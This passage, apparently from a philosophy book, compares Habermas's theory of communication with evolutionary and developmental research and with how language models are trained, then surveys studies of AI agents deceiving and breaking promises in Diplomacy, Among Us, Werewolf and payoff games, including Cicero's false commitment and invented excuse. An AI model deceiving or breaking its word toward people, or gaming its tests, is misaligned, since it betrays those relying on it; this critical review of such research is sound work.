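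### Why would anyone point at a bucket?

The American psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks human communication grew out of shared intentionality, which is missing from animal signals. Shared intentionality is the ability to form joint goals and attend to things together, with each person aware that the other is doing so. Suppose two people are looking for a lost key and one points at a chair. The other looks under it because she knows they are both looking for the key and assumes he means to help.

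To understand someone who points, the recipient has to infer both what he is pointing at and why he wants her to notice it. *Production and Comprehension of Gestures between Orang-Utans* (2015) distinguishes these two inferences. According to *Human thinking, shared intentionality, and egocentric biases*, Tomasello argues that people evolved such skill at reading minds because they needed it for cooperative communication, in which the recipient has to grasp that the communicator *intends* her to *know* something. Many researchers have supposed instead that people evolved it to outwit rivals and avoid being outwitted.

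His main evidence is the object-choice task, in which an experimenter hides food or a toy in one of two closed containers and points to the right one. Infants choose correctly 64% of the time at 14 months and 77% at 18 months, where guessing would give 50%. Chimpanzees usually do no better than chance, although they follow people's gaze and will fetch food they can see. *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing* (2012) explains that chimpanzees fail when the food is hidden because a closed container is not interesting in itself, so they have to work out why anyone would point at it.

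Training can produce success without this understanding. *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy* describes an experiment with seven chimpanzees that had learned over many trials to pick the box a person pointed to. When the experimenters moved the pointing finger further from the box, five of the seven fell from 100% correct to chance. When the person sat closer to the wrong box while pointing at the right one, all seven chose the wrong box. They had apparently learned to choose the box nearest the hand. Three-year-old children got the same tests right from the first trial.

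Tomasello also looked at what apes try to communicate. Human infants of about a year hold up or point out things merely to share their interest in them. In *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* (2022), he reports that he and Malinda Carpenter never saw three young, human-raised chimpanzees do this, even in situations set up to encourage it. Other researchers found the same with three infant chimpanzees and their mothers. Apes do direct people's attention, but they do it to get food or a scratch.

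### What the chimpanzees may have missed

Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, offer a different explanation for the failures. A chimpanzee looking for food may not be paying attention to people unless it sees them as competitors. Earlier researchers noticed that chimpanzees follow a pointing-like gesture more readily when the person seems to be competing with them for the food. Ape studies have also tended to place the containers close together, so the animal can focus on them and miss the person, whereas dog studies usually spread them out. The usual comparison, in which dogs do better than chimpanzees, may therefore be unfair.

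Melis and colleagues tested nine chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary. Two boxes were placed 150 cm apart, and one held tools that the chimpanzee needed to get grapes with a person's help. The chimpanzee had a key that would open only one box. The person squatted midway between the boxes and pointed with an arm held across her body, so that her hand was not much nearer to the correct box. Each chimpanzee had 12 trials of each kind.

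| What the experimenter did | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Pointed and looked at the box, called the chimpanzee's name and made food grunts | 73% |
| Pointed and looked at the box | 53% |
| Looked at the box and made food grunts | 46% |

Only the first result was significantly above chance. Six of the nine chimpanzees got at least nine trials right in that condition, while only one did so with silent pointing. Three of those six had also taken part in the 2012 study reporting that chimpanzees don't understand pointing.

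This is good evidence that the earlier failures were partly due to inattention, but weaker evidence that the chimpanzees understood that the person wanted to help them. They didn't improve over the trials, so they probably didn't learn to follow the outstretched arm during the experiment. But an animal that has lived around keepers for years may already have learned that an outstretched arm shows where useful things are, and the name and grunts may only have made it look up. Melis and colleagues also can't tell whether the name, the grunts or the combination made the difference.

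An earlier, larger study of 138 chimpanzees, which Melis and colleagues discuss, found that 43% passed. But in that study the person's finger was right beside the correct container, as it was when the seven trained chimpanzees succeeded.

The new experiment does not affect Tomasello's finding about showing and pointing just to share an interest, though six young apes are a small sample for a claim about a species. Apes may understand helpful gestures better than he thought and still have little wish to make them. The difference between apes and humans would then be one of motive. That is closer to what Habermas needs than a difference in the ability to interpret gestures, because a person can use that ability to mislead.

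### Trust that depends on checking

Tomasello describes people who share a task. *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), by the French cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, Clément and colleagues, starts from the fact that people also talk to those whose interests differ from theirs. In their account, the hearer usually wants true and relevant information, while the speaker wants to produce some effect in the hearer. If a falsehood would produce that effect better, the speaker has a reason to use it.

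"Epistemic Vigilance" proposes that people have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, which evolved together with human communication. It compares this vigilance to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they also watch where others are going, mostly without noticing, and grow more alert when someone lurches toward them. In the same way, people can trust what others say because they are ready to notice when something is wrong.

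The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues found evidence that people believe first and check later. Their participants read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had a reason to care what a Monishna was. When researchers later used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

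This shows that acceptance isn't always automatic, but not how good people are at catching lies. Sperber and colleagues infer that people must calibrate their trust well enough, because communication is so widespread despite the risk of being deceived. But widespread communication requires only that listeners benefit on average, as with the birds' alarm calls, and they can do so even if a great many frauds succeed.

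Vigilance also separates human hearers from most animal receivers, because a person can understand a claim and still reject it. Vervet monkeys stop reacting to an individual that has given a series of false alarms. Sperber and colleagues think it simpler to suppose that the monkeys come to treat that individual's calls as noise than that they disbelieve them. If so, the monkeys aren't rejecting a claim, because they no longer take the calls as claims. The ability of Habermas's hearer to understand the professor's request and dispute her right to make it may be peculiar to humans.

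### Reasons for an audience

Honest speakers may fail to convince vigilant hearers of something true. In 2011 Sperber and Hugo Mercier proposed that reasoning evolved to solve this problem. According to their argumentative theory, people produce reasons mainly to persuade others and justify themselves, and they assess other people's reasons to decide what to believe.

The theory offers an explanation for why people are very good at finding support for what they already think and poor at finding objections to it. This bias is useful to an advocate, provided that someone else is looking for the objections, though it would be a strange defect in someone trying to discover the truth alone.

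In a well-known puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must someone turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? The right answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose E and 4, but nothing behind the 4 could break it. About one person in ten solves such puzzles alone, whereas groups that talk them over do far better. Groups tend to settle on the correct answer because its supporters can explain it and the others can see that the explanation works.

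Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues later tricked people into assessing their own earlier arguments as if someone else had written them. Of those who fell for the trick, more than half rejected the arguments, and they were more likely to reject bad ones than good ones. They evidently held other people's reasons to a higher standard than their own.

These experiments show how people reason now, but they are also consistent with other evolutionary histories. Reasoning might have evolved for planning, and people might have become biased in their own favour for separate reasons. The theory is still a serious rival to Habermas's account of why people give reasons. It explains how speakers who want to get their way and hearers who don't want to be misled could develop a practice in which good arguments often win, without anyone having to prefer agreement to success. But the practice works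 only if hearers respond to the quality of reasons, and they benefit from doing so because they want to know what is true.

### What an origin can establish

Biologists ask why selection favoured a behaviour, while Habermas asks what attitude a speaker takes toward a hearer. Selection may have favoured warning relatives because relatives share genes, but a mother who shouts to her child about a car is not calculating genetic advantage. Selection for reproductive success alone can produce sincere speakers. Dawkins and Krebs could therefore have been right about selection without showing that people manipulate each other whenever they talk.

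If Tomasello is right, strategic speech depends historically on cooperative speech, because people could exploit the habit of helpful communication only once it existed. This resembles developmental dependence, but in the species rather than the child. We can't infer from it whether each lie needs an honest act to support it, or whether we can explain lying without mentioning sincerity.

It also doesn't make strategic speech defective, just as surgery isn't a lesser task because surgeons depend on anaesthetists. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of their descendants flew, but using them for flight isn't a misuse.

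An obligation to tell the truth would have to come from facts about speakers today, such as what they have promised or what they expect of one another. A cooperative origin might help explain these expectations, but a person who breaks a promise today would be no less at fault if speech began as manipulation.

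## How children join a shared world, and what training on text supplies

A cooperative origin might explain why people talk at all, but each child still has to learn what the speakers around her take for granted. The developmental version of the parasitism thesis concerns this learning. On this version, strategic speakers needed to be around mostly sincere people to learn to talk. Language models learned words differently, so they allow a new kind of test of the claim.

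### Beer on a building site

The German philosopher Edmund Husserl made the term "lifeworld" prominent in the 1930s. He argued that scientists rely on a world of everyday experience that their theories leave out. A physicist reading a dial takes for granted that the dial will stay where it is and that a colleague would see the same number. The Austrian-born sociologist Alfred Schutz extended the idea to social life. Someone who posts a letter counts on strangers to deliver it, though all he knows about them is what postal workers typically do.

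Habermas starts with people who are already talking, whereas Husserl and Schutz started from one person's experience and had trouble explaining how separate people come to share a world. In *The Theory of Communicative Action*, he imagines an older building worker who tells a new colleague to fetch beer for the mid-morning break. The newcomer might reply that he isn't thirsty, and discover that the custom holds regardless. He might ask whose turn it will be tomorrow, not realizing that the older man gave him the order because he is new. If he comes from a region without such breaks, he might ask why he should stop working. Each reply turns part of the shared background into something the crew can explain or dispute.

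Habermas divides the lifeworld into three parts. Culture is the stock of knowledge people use to interpret a situation, such as what a mid-morning break is. Society, in a narrow sense, consists of the norms and memberships they recognise, such as the rule that the newest man fetches the beer. Personality consists of the abilities that let someone speak, act and answer for what he does. In *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society*, Habermas calls the processes that renew these parts cultural reproduction, social integration and socialization. He suspects that societies suffer when money and administrative power take over these processes, though he says that researchers have to test this. For example, a site manager who pays a man to fetch beer can't make the crew accept him by paying them too.

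Nobody can spell out a lifeworld all at once. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as know-how that forms a connected whole. A newcomer who questions the beer custom relies on the meanings of his words and on the crew's willingness to answer him. He can question those later, but only by relying on something else. No finished list of this know-how exists, either. The crew, for example, has no view on whether a drone may fetch the beer until somebody tries it.

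Habermas used this point against Hans-Georg Gadamer, a philosopher of interpretation who he thought gave tradition too much authority. Habermas held that people can never examine their whole background, but they can argue about parts of it and revise them. It seems right that they can't examine all of it. The claim that they can revise parts is more optimistic, since a crew may never meet the situation that would make it notice a particular assumption.

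The American philosopher John Searle described something similar, which he called the Background. "The cat is on the mat" seems to have a plain meaning, but it is unclear what would make it true of a cat and a mat floating in outer space, where neither is above the other. Adding "where there is gravity" to the sentence would not fully solve the problem, because the addition relies on further assumptions.

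Searle's Background consists of capacities in an individual's head. A man crosses a room without holding a belief that the floor will bear him, and his ability to walk is neither true nor false. Habermas's lifeworld belongs to a group, and parts of it can become claims that someone rejects. Whether a machine has a background therefore depends on its capacities for Searle, while Habermas would also require that the machine share that background with others who can hold the machine to it.

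### Learning to answer for oneself

Habermas was born with a cleft palate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said early operations made him aware of how much people depend on one another, and that his childhood difficulty speaking may partly explain his interest in communication.

Habermas took his account of growing up largely from the American philosopher and social psychologist George Herbert Mead. A girl who plays shop, first as the customer and then as the shopkeeper, learns to see her own offer as the other person sees it. In a team game, she has to know what every player expects of every other. Mead called this organised set of expectations the "generalised other". He thought a child gets a sense of self by applying such expectations to her own conduct.

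In *Moral Development and Ego Identity*, Habermas divides this learning into three levels. A small child deals with particular wishes and their consequences. She understands "Don't touch the stove" as something her father wants, and expects a scolding if she touches it. Once she learns roles, she can distinguish what she ought to do from what somebody wants. If she and her father take turns feeding the cat, either of them is at fault for forgetting. An adolescent can also ask whether a norm is justified, using principles that don't depend on any one role. People who reach this level have what Habermas calls ego identity, meaning that they can change or refuse roles and still give a coherent account of who they are.

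He connects these levels with the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who put moral dilemmas to young people and classified the reasons they gave into stages. Suppose a boy has broken a neighbour's window, and the neighbour asks the boy's sister who did it. At each stage she might have a different reason for telling the truth.

| Stage | The sister's reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Punishment and obedience | She will be in trouble if she lies |
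| 2. Exchange of favours | The neighbour lets her use the trampoline |
| 3. Approval | A good girl doesn't lie to neighbours |
| 4. Law and order | A community needs rules against lying |
| 5. Social contract | Everyone could agree to rules that protect people's property |
| 6. Universal principles | She owes the truth to anyone in the neighbour's position |

Kohlberg had not shown why the stages should come in this order, so Habermas tried to derive them from reciprocity. Reciprocity is incomplete when two people may expect different things of each other, as parents and children do, and complete when both may expect the same. A child who understands only particular actions can obey in return for safety (stage 1, incomplete reciprocity) or make a trade (stage 2, complete reciprocity). When she understands roles, she can apply incomplete reciprocity to people she knows (stage 3) or to a whole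 system of rules (stage 4). Principles require complete reciprocity. Habermas also adds a seventh stage, at which people work out together what they need, instead of each testing norms alone.

He presents the underlying hierarchy as a conjecture, and there is little evidence for the top of the scale. Kohlberg found so few people at stage 6 that he stopped scoring it. Carol Gilligan, another psychologist, objected that a scale built on interviews with boys ranks care for particular people too low. These doubts don't undermine the more modest claim that matters most for Habermas's theory of communication, which is that children learn to distinguish a valid norm from somebody's wish through people who hold them to norms.

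Children don't simply absorb the norms they are given. *Learning and Communicative Rationality* (Rasmussen, 2007) recounts Habermas's explanation of the student protests of the 1960s. Many of the radicals had liberal upbringings free of economic need, which gave them dispositions that clashed with the routines and status competition of the society they were about to join. Their upbringing had prepared them to object to that society but, in Habermas's view, not to discuss it constructively with its members.

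### Children who bargain

The sister at stage 2 treats her neighbour as a trading partner. Kohlberg compares human relations at this stage to those of a marketplace, and places the stage before those at which children regard norms as binding. Habermas also sees the ability to handle society "from strategic points of view" as part of growing autonomy. In a 1983 essay on moral development, he says that strategic competence and the capacity for norm-governed action develop in parallel from children's early quarrels and cooperation.

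A boy who hides a biscuit from his brother has to work out where his brother will look. He needs the same skill to leave the biscuit where his brother will find it. Mead's role-taking therefore prepares children to deceive as well as to cooperate, and the order in which these abilities develop does not support the idea that children begin as communicative speakers and learn strategy later.

A toddler's early demands and bargains are probably neither strategic nor communicative in the adult sense, and both adult forms develop out of them. An adult who acts strategically can recognise a norm and decide to get round it. A toddler can't do this because she doesn't yet distinguish the norm from what her father wants.

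Adults talk to a child, answer her and correct her long before she can do the same for them. The developmental version of the parasitism thesis is plausible if it means that strategic speakers needed adults like these to learn to talk. It is much less plausible as a claim about the child's own motives. Even on the plausible reading, it applies only to human beings, unless training on text involves something that serves the same function.

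### Who answers a model back?

Developers train a model in stages, some of which resemble an upbringing more than others. In instruction tuning, a part of post-training, the model imitates written examples of good answers. Character training aims to give it stable traits, such as curiosity or frankness.

| Stage | What the learner picks up | What an error costs | Who answers back | Can the learner contest the norm? |
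|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood | Language, roles, a sense of self | Failed plans, scoldings, lost trust | Family, friends, strangers | Increasingly |
| Pretraining | How texts continue | An adjustment of the weights | Nobody | No |
| Instruction tuning | What a helpful answer looks like | An adjustment toward the written example | Nobody | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Whatever scores well | A lower score | A test, a rater or a scoring model | No, though it may find a way round the test |
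| Character training | Consistent traits and values | A worse rating against the developers' description | Usually a model | Only if developers ask for objections and act on them |

In pretraining, the penalty for an error is a number, usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that followed. If the text is "The cat is on the mat" and the model assigned "mat" a probability of 10%, the penalty is 2.30. At 50%, it would be 0.69.

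The training program then moves on to the next position using the real text, not the model's guess, so no listener responds to a wrong word. But a child who says "mat" when she wants her blanket gets a puzzled look or the wrong object, finds out that her listener has misunderstood, and has to try again.

Pretraining can still teach a great deal about social life. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) traces the method to an idea from 1950s linguistics, which J. R. Firth summed up as "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." In text, promises appear alongside reminders, excuses and reproaches, so a model that predicts text well has to learn what people do when someone breaks a promise.

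A model might only store such exchanges. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up replies its makers had written in advance. Blockhead could recite the conversation on the building site, but if the shop were shut, it could respond only if its makers had written a reply for that case. Millière and Buckner argue that language models can reproduce long passages from memory but can also combine patterns flexibly into new text.

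Instruction tuning uses the same kind of penalty on better-chosen text. Reinforcement learning is closer to childhood in that it is the first stage at which the model's own output has a consequence. But the model gets a score without a reason, whereas the girl who is scolded for forgetting the cat can ask why it matters and point out that her father forgot last week.

Character training comes closest to what Habermas describes. In one version, a model judges its own answers against the developers' description of its traits, and the developers train it on those judgments. Habermas holds that children make outside demands their own partly by actively repeating what was first done to them. A girl who was scolded for touching the stove scolds her doll for it. A model that rates its own answers does something similar. But the girl will later hold her parents to the rule, whereas the developers'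 description stays fixed throughout the training run. Later fine-tuning can also change the character.

Children and models also learn in different orders. Habermas thinks children can't skip any of Kohlberg's stages of moral development, because each builds on the one before. A model is trained on playground threats, legal codes and Kant together, and can soon write in the style of any stage. Its arguments about universal principles are therefore weak evidence of moral development. Habermas knew of a similar gap between reasoning and conduct in people, who may reason at one stage but fall back to a lower one in a real conflict. For models, too, conduct under pressure is better evidence of moral development than written arguments.

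### Manners, grammar and misunderstandings

Monti reports that in 2024 the linguist Kyle Mahowald and colleagues distinguished formal from functional competence. Formal competence is the ability to produce well-formed words and sentences. Functional competence is the ability to use language to achieve things in the world, which also takes reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of the situation. The researchers credited models with much of the first and much less of the second. The distinction is still useful, but their assessment of models is out of date, since agents now finish long tasks by reading, writing and using tools.

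Some linguists doubted that training on text supplies even the formal half of language ability. They argued that a system with human-like grammar should find it hard to learn "impossible" languages, whose rules no human language follows, and that language models would learn anything. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) cites evidence against the claim about language models. Researchers trained GPT-2, a small early model, on impossible languages, and it did significantly worse than on English.

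Another doubt is that language models train on far more language than children encounter. According to Millière and Buckner, Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, whereas a child has met something like 100 million words by the age of 13. Since 2023, an annual competition called BabyLM has asked researchers to train models on at most 100 million words. On the organisers' tests, which dealt largely with grammar and sentence understanding, the first year's winning entries beat some models trained on trillions of words. A learner evidently doesn't need trillions of words to acquire formal competence. But the small models still learned from a written record, including transcripts of adults talking to children, rather than from adults talking to them. The 2025 competition added a track in which models could learn by interacting with a teacher.

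Models can also predict what most people find rude, even without embodied experience. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues had models predict how appropriate people would find behaviour in 555 everyday situations. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average human judgment than any single participant. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of participants and GPT-5 better than 97.8%.

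The comparison favours the models because each participant gave her own opinion, quirks included, while a system trained on millions of writers is well placed to estimate an average. The models also made systematic errors, which they tended to share. A person who makes small errors in manners usually learns of them from other people's faces.

Speakers need to notice such signals because misunderstanding is common. They clear up most of it in passing, by asking what someone meant or reminding them of a fact. What Habermas calls discourse is for disagreements that these small repairs don't resolve. The models of 2024 and 2025 were weak at making such repairs. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh et al., 2025) compared conversations between people with conversations between people and models. The models were about a third as likely as people to start a clarification and a sixteenth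 as likely to ask a follow-up question. Early failures of this kind predicted later breakdowns.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Philippe Laban and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces and gave models one piece per turn. Average performance fell by 39%. Models did nearly as well as with the original instructions when they got all the pieces in a single message, so missing information doesn't explain most of the drop. The models tended to guess early what the user wanted and then stick to that guess.

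Post-training may be part of the cause. Raters who compare single responses will often prefer a complete answer to a clarifying question, even if the question would have saved time later. If so, the results show a habit that developers could change, and they don't establish that models can't repair a misunderstanding.

### A lifeworld, a record or a loan

These findings mostly count against one account of a model's background, that it has a lifeworld of its own. If it did, it should take much the same things for granted in every conversation and notice unprompted when someone violates those assumptions. But models have been slow to notice misunderstandings, and their judgments of governments change with the language of the question.

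A model might instead have a record of many lifeworlds. Gvoždiak describes a version of this view from the philosopher Reto Gubelmann, in which the norms of a community's speech leave traces in training data that models can learn. If this is right, models should know the customs of many different communities and move easily between them when the language or the prompt changes. Models trained on similar text should also share mistakes, as they did in the study of everyday norms. Gaps should appear where people had no need to write something down. For example, a model asked to plan a break on a building site may suggest coffee, because most breaks described in writing involve coffee.

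On the third account, a model borrows the user's lifeworld. Its success should then depend on what the user supplies, and the user should have to do most of the repairing. One result is what Gvoždiak calls "context frustration", in which people give a model more and more context, find that its grasp of the context gets worse, and end up having to create the conditions for the conversation on both sides. The experiment with split instructions partly fits this account, since the models did well when one message contained all the instructions.

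But a model can't borrow all of its background from the user. If nobody can spell out a lifeworld all at once, no user can type one into a request. A longer briefing wouldn't be enough for the newcomer on the building site, because the older man doesn't know which of his assumptions the newcomer lacks. A model that copes with a two-line request must be filling in the rest from the record it was trained on. The best account of current models is therefore probably that the record supplies the usual background and the user corrects it.

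Text conveys culture better than it conveys the other two parts of the lifeworld. It also describes norms and memberships in detail, but reading about a crew's customs doesn't make the reader a member. For that, the reader needs other people who count on him and whom he can hold to account in turn. Monti finds something close to this missing when he denies that models are communicative agents.

Agents that keep a memory and work with the same people for months could change this. A team and its agent might develop customs that no training text contains. If the agent followed these customs when no instruction mentioned them, and objected when a colleague broke one, the first account would be much harder to dismiss.

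## What language-model agents do when deception pays

Language models learn from a human record that contains broken promises and bluffs as well as kept promises. The debating agents in Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's experiment gained nothing by changing how they wrote, but agents that play games against each other can gain a great deal by misleading an opponent. Researchers also know each agent's role and moves in these games, so they can check much of what it says.

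### An ally whose plans could change

In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, entered an agent called Cicero in an online league for the board game Diplomacy. Seven players each command a European power, negotiate in private messages, and then submit their moves at the same time. Players need allies to make progress, but they are free to break their agreements.

Cicero combined a planner with a language model. According to Meta, Cicero predicted what every player would do. The planner refined this prediction and chose an intent, meaning the target moves for Cicero and the player it was messaging. The language model wrote several candidate messages to fit the intent, and filters removed any that were nonsense, contradicted the intent or would have weakened Cicero's position.

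Cicero's developers wanted it to be largely honest, and they counted a message as honest if it matched the moves Cicero intended when sending it. This standard is close to Habermas's weak form of communicative action, in which speakers are truthful about the facts and their plans but need not share any norm. But Cicero could promise peace, find a better move a turn later and attack, without sending a message that was dishonest by this standard. The standard also covered only moves, not anything else Cicero might say about itself.

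Cicero played 40 games against people, who mostly assumed it was human. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that it scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Its messages may have contributed little to these results. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran two dozen more games between Cicero and people for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). Cicero consistently outplayed people through strategy, but it was weak at both deception and persuasion.

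Cicero did deceive people, though. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, describes it making a commitment it never intended to keep, breaking a non-aggression pact by attacking, and telling a plain lie about an absence. A technical fault had taken Cicero offline for ten minutes, but it explained the absence by mentioning a girlfriend.

These cases probably have different causes. One would expect a planner that can revise its plans to break a pact. The excuse about a girlfriend had nothing to do with any move, and a language model trained on human players' messages could produce it without any plan to deceive. The commitment is the most serious case, because it would break even the developers' narrow rule. But USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* reports that expert players rated about 10% of Cicero's messages as inconsistent with its plan or the state of the game. A false promise could therefore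 occur because the language model failed to follow the planner, although it would do just as much harm to an ally who relied on it.

### Impostors and werewolves

A player can win Diplomacy without lying, but in the computer game *Among Us* a few players are secretly impostors and can hardly avoid lying. The other players, called crewmates, do small tasks around a spaceship while the impostors try to kill them unseen. When someone finds a body, everyone meets to discuss who did it and vote on whom to eject. The party game Werewolf works in much the same way, with villagers and werewolves.

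An impostor who says "I was doing my tasks" is trying to create a false belief, so the statement is concealed strategic action. But everyone who plays has accepted that some players will lie. Habermas could fairly say that these lies take place within an agreement, and that telling them does not show that a model would deceive people who had not agreed to play.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested 18 models in a text version of the game *Among Us*. An early version of the study covered 810 games, with prompts that gave only the rules. Crewmates almost never lied, so the models weren't lying indiscriminately. Of the 18 models, those trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception.

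That comparison depends on how deception is measured. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) ran 8,718 games with 21 models and argues that winning as an impostor is a poor measure. Before and after each meeting, Mirakhor asked every player how likely each other player was to be an impostor. In games where a model played against copies of itself, every model's impostors were, on average, under more suspicion after a meeting than before it.

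| Model | Impostor win rate against copies of itself | Average rise in suspicion (1 = certainty) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 0.112 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16% | 0.167 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20% | 0.156 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37% | 0.020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 0.023 |

The smallest of these models, Llama 3.2 3B, won most often as an impostor largely because its crewmates were the worst at spotting one. When Mirakhor matched different models against each other, impostors' ratings correlated weakly with how well they lowered suspicion (0.22) and more strongly with how well they survived while making kills (0.47). Impostors won about 7% of games when there was one impostor and about 45% when there were two.

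Mirakhor concludes that these models are good at detecting impostors and poor at deceiving crewmates. His argument about win rates is persuasive, but his own measure also has a problem. Suspicion of a guilty player should rise in a meeting where witnesses share what they saw. The impostor's lies might have kept it from rising further, but showing that would require a comparison with impostors who stayed silent.

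His software also restricted what impostors could say. It rejected any statement that placed the speaker in a room it had not visited, and the model had to try again. Impostors therefore could not use the simplest false alibi. The software also rejected confessions.

Impostors in another version of the game had more freedom and still told few outright lies. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games in which every player was the small model Llama 3.2. A second model, Gemini, classed 91.2% of the deceptive utterances as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal talk that misleads, and only 2.2% as falsehoods. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that post-training penalises false statements but not vague ones, which it may even reward.

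That is plausible, but Gemini also detected mostly equivocation among crewmates, who had no crime to hide. Some of this equivocation was probably ordinary vagueness from a small model. Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections. Milkowski and Weninger attribute this to social pressure, but games with more ejections also tend to have more meetings, and so more talk of every kind. No type of deception predicted who won.

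They also sorted utterances by speech act and report that 98% were directives, attempts to get the hearer to do something. This figure is hard to accept because Gemini's three labelling runs agreed on only 41% of utterances. If each run had labelled 98% as directives, the runs would have agreed on at least 94%.

In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), speakers judged their own honesty in 100 games of Werewolf. According to the summary, the games produced 7,320 statements and werewolves spoke deceptively in 31% of turns. But the detailed results cover 324 statements, and there werewolves labelled 76% of their own statements deceptive, while villagers, who have little reason to lie, labelled 71% of theirs deceptive. Whatever the correct totals are, villagers applied the label almost as often as werewolves did, so it is not a good measure of lying. Measures based on wording have a similar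 weakness. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), another study of Werewolf, notes that earlier work suggested linguistic cues to test but did not validate them as measures of deception by models.

Agents can also deceive without saying anything. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, moved *Among Us* into the 3D world of Minecraft, where an impostor can pretend to work on a task, follow a victim or flee before anyone arrives. They ran 192 matches with two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, and varied the software around them, such as the agents' memory, their planning and whether the prompt explained deceptive tactics or only the rules. Even with the same model, the impostors' win rate changed with these settings.

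In a comparison of several models, those that won as impostors differed from those that lost mainly in how well they imitated ordinary crewmates. So a study with one prompt and one set-up can't show how much of the deception is due to the model. Studies confined to text also miss deception that involves no validity claims, such as when an impostor stands at a control panel and pretends to repair it.

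### Who keeps a promise in Diplomacy?

Diplomacy is a better test of commitment because its rules allow betrayal but don't assign any player the role of liar. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets general-purpose models play without special training. They had four models each play France in eight games, and used GPT-4o to identify the promises in each model's messages and check them against its next moves. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. The share varied even more by what was promised than by model.

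| Model | Defence pact | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for another's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |

Duffy and colleagues think this pattern suggests that models understand how much each promise limits them strategically, and keep the ones that limit them least. The pattern could also come from errors in writing orders. A player keeps a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but has to write a correct order to keep a promise of support. The models often got such orders wrong, and the researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of the supposed betrayals must be mistakes.

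Mistakes are less likely to explain the difference between Gemini and Kimi K2. Kimi K2 promised nearly twice as many joint attacks as Gemini, and every model often failed to carry those out. But if Kimi K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them. It also broke neutrality promises, which are the easiest to keep, three times as often as Gemini. This suggests that some models are more willing than others to break promises, though each model played only eight games and the judges agreed only moderately.

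Negotiating may also have restrained one model. OpenAI's o3 clearly outscored Kimi K2 when the players could not exchange messages, but scored only slightly higher when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 became reluctant to take territory from its allies. But Kimi K2 may have gained more than o3 from negotiating, so the result doesn't establish that o3's agreements constrained it.

### Promises the models never made

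*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined more exactly when models break their word, using simple games in which the gain from each broken promise could be calculated. It tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six games with three to five players. The models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of cases.

In one game, three players each have 5 tokens and decide how many to put in a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally. If all three keep a promise to put in 5, each ends up with 7.5. If one player secretly puts in nothing, that player ends up with 10 and the others with 5 each. Shi and colleagues call this a selfish lie because it benefits the liar but lowers the group's total from 22.5 to 20.

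Some broken promises hurt nobody. Suppose that one volunteer is enough to save a group from a loss, and two of the three players have promised to volunteer. Volunteers get nothing, and everyone else gets $1. If one of the two backs out, she gains $1 and the others are no worse off. Models took opportunities to gain by breaking a promise 73% of the time when this would not harm the group, and 38% of the time when any gain would come at the group's expense. A model that maximized only its own payoff should have taken both kinds of opportunity, so harm to others seems to have made some difference. But the two figures come partly from different games, and some of the gap may arise because some games need harder arithmetic than others.

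It is doubtful whether these models broke promises, because the researchers chose the announcements themselves, so that every model would face the same situations, and told each model in the prompt what it had "publicly announced". They also described the model as an agent in a strategic game and told it to maximise its payout. Shi and colleagues expect that models would break their own promises too, but that doesn't follow, because a model that chose its own announcement could announce something it meant to do.

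*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* gives even more explicit instructions. Its prompt describes messages as "strategic communication tools to influence behavior" and not as binding commitments, so a model that says one thing and does another is not breaking any rule it was given.

Shi and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.1, to review what the models wrote before acting in 20,428 cases where a model did not do what it had announced. Most models usually gave no sign of recognising that they were breaking their announcement. Shi and colleagues call this unreflective payoff optimisation, and add that a model may take account of things it doesn't write down.

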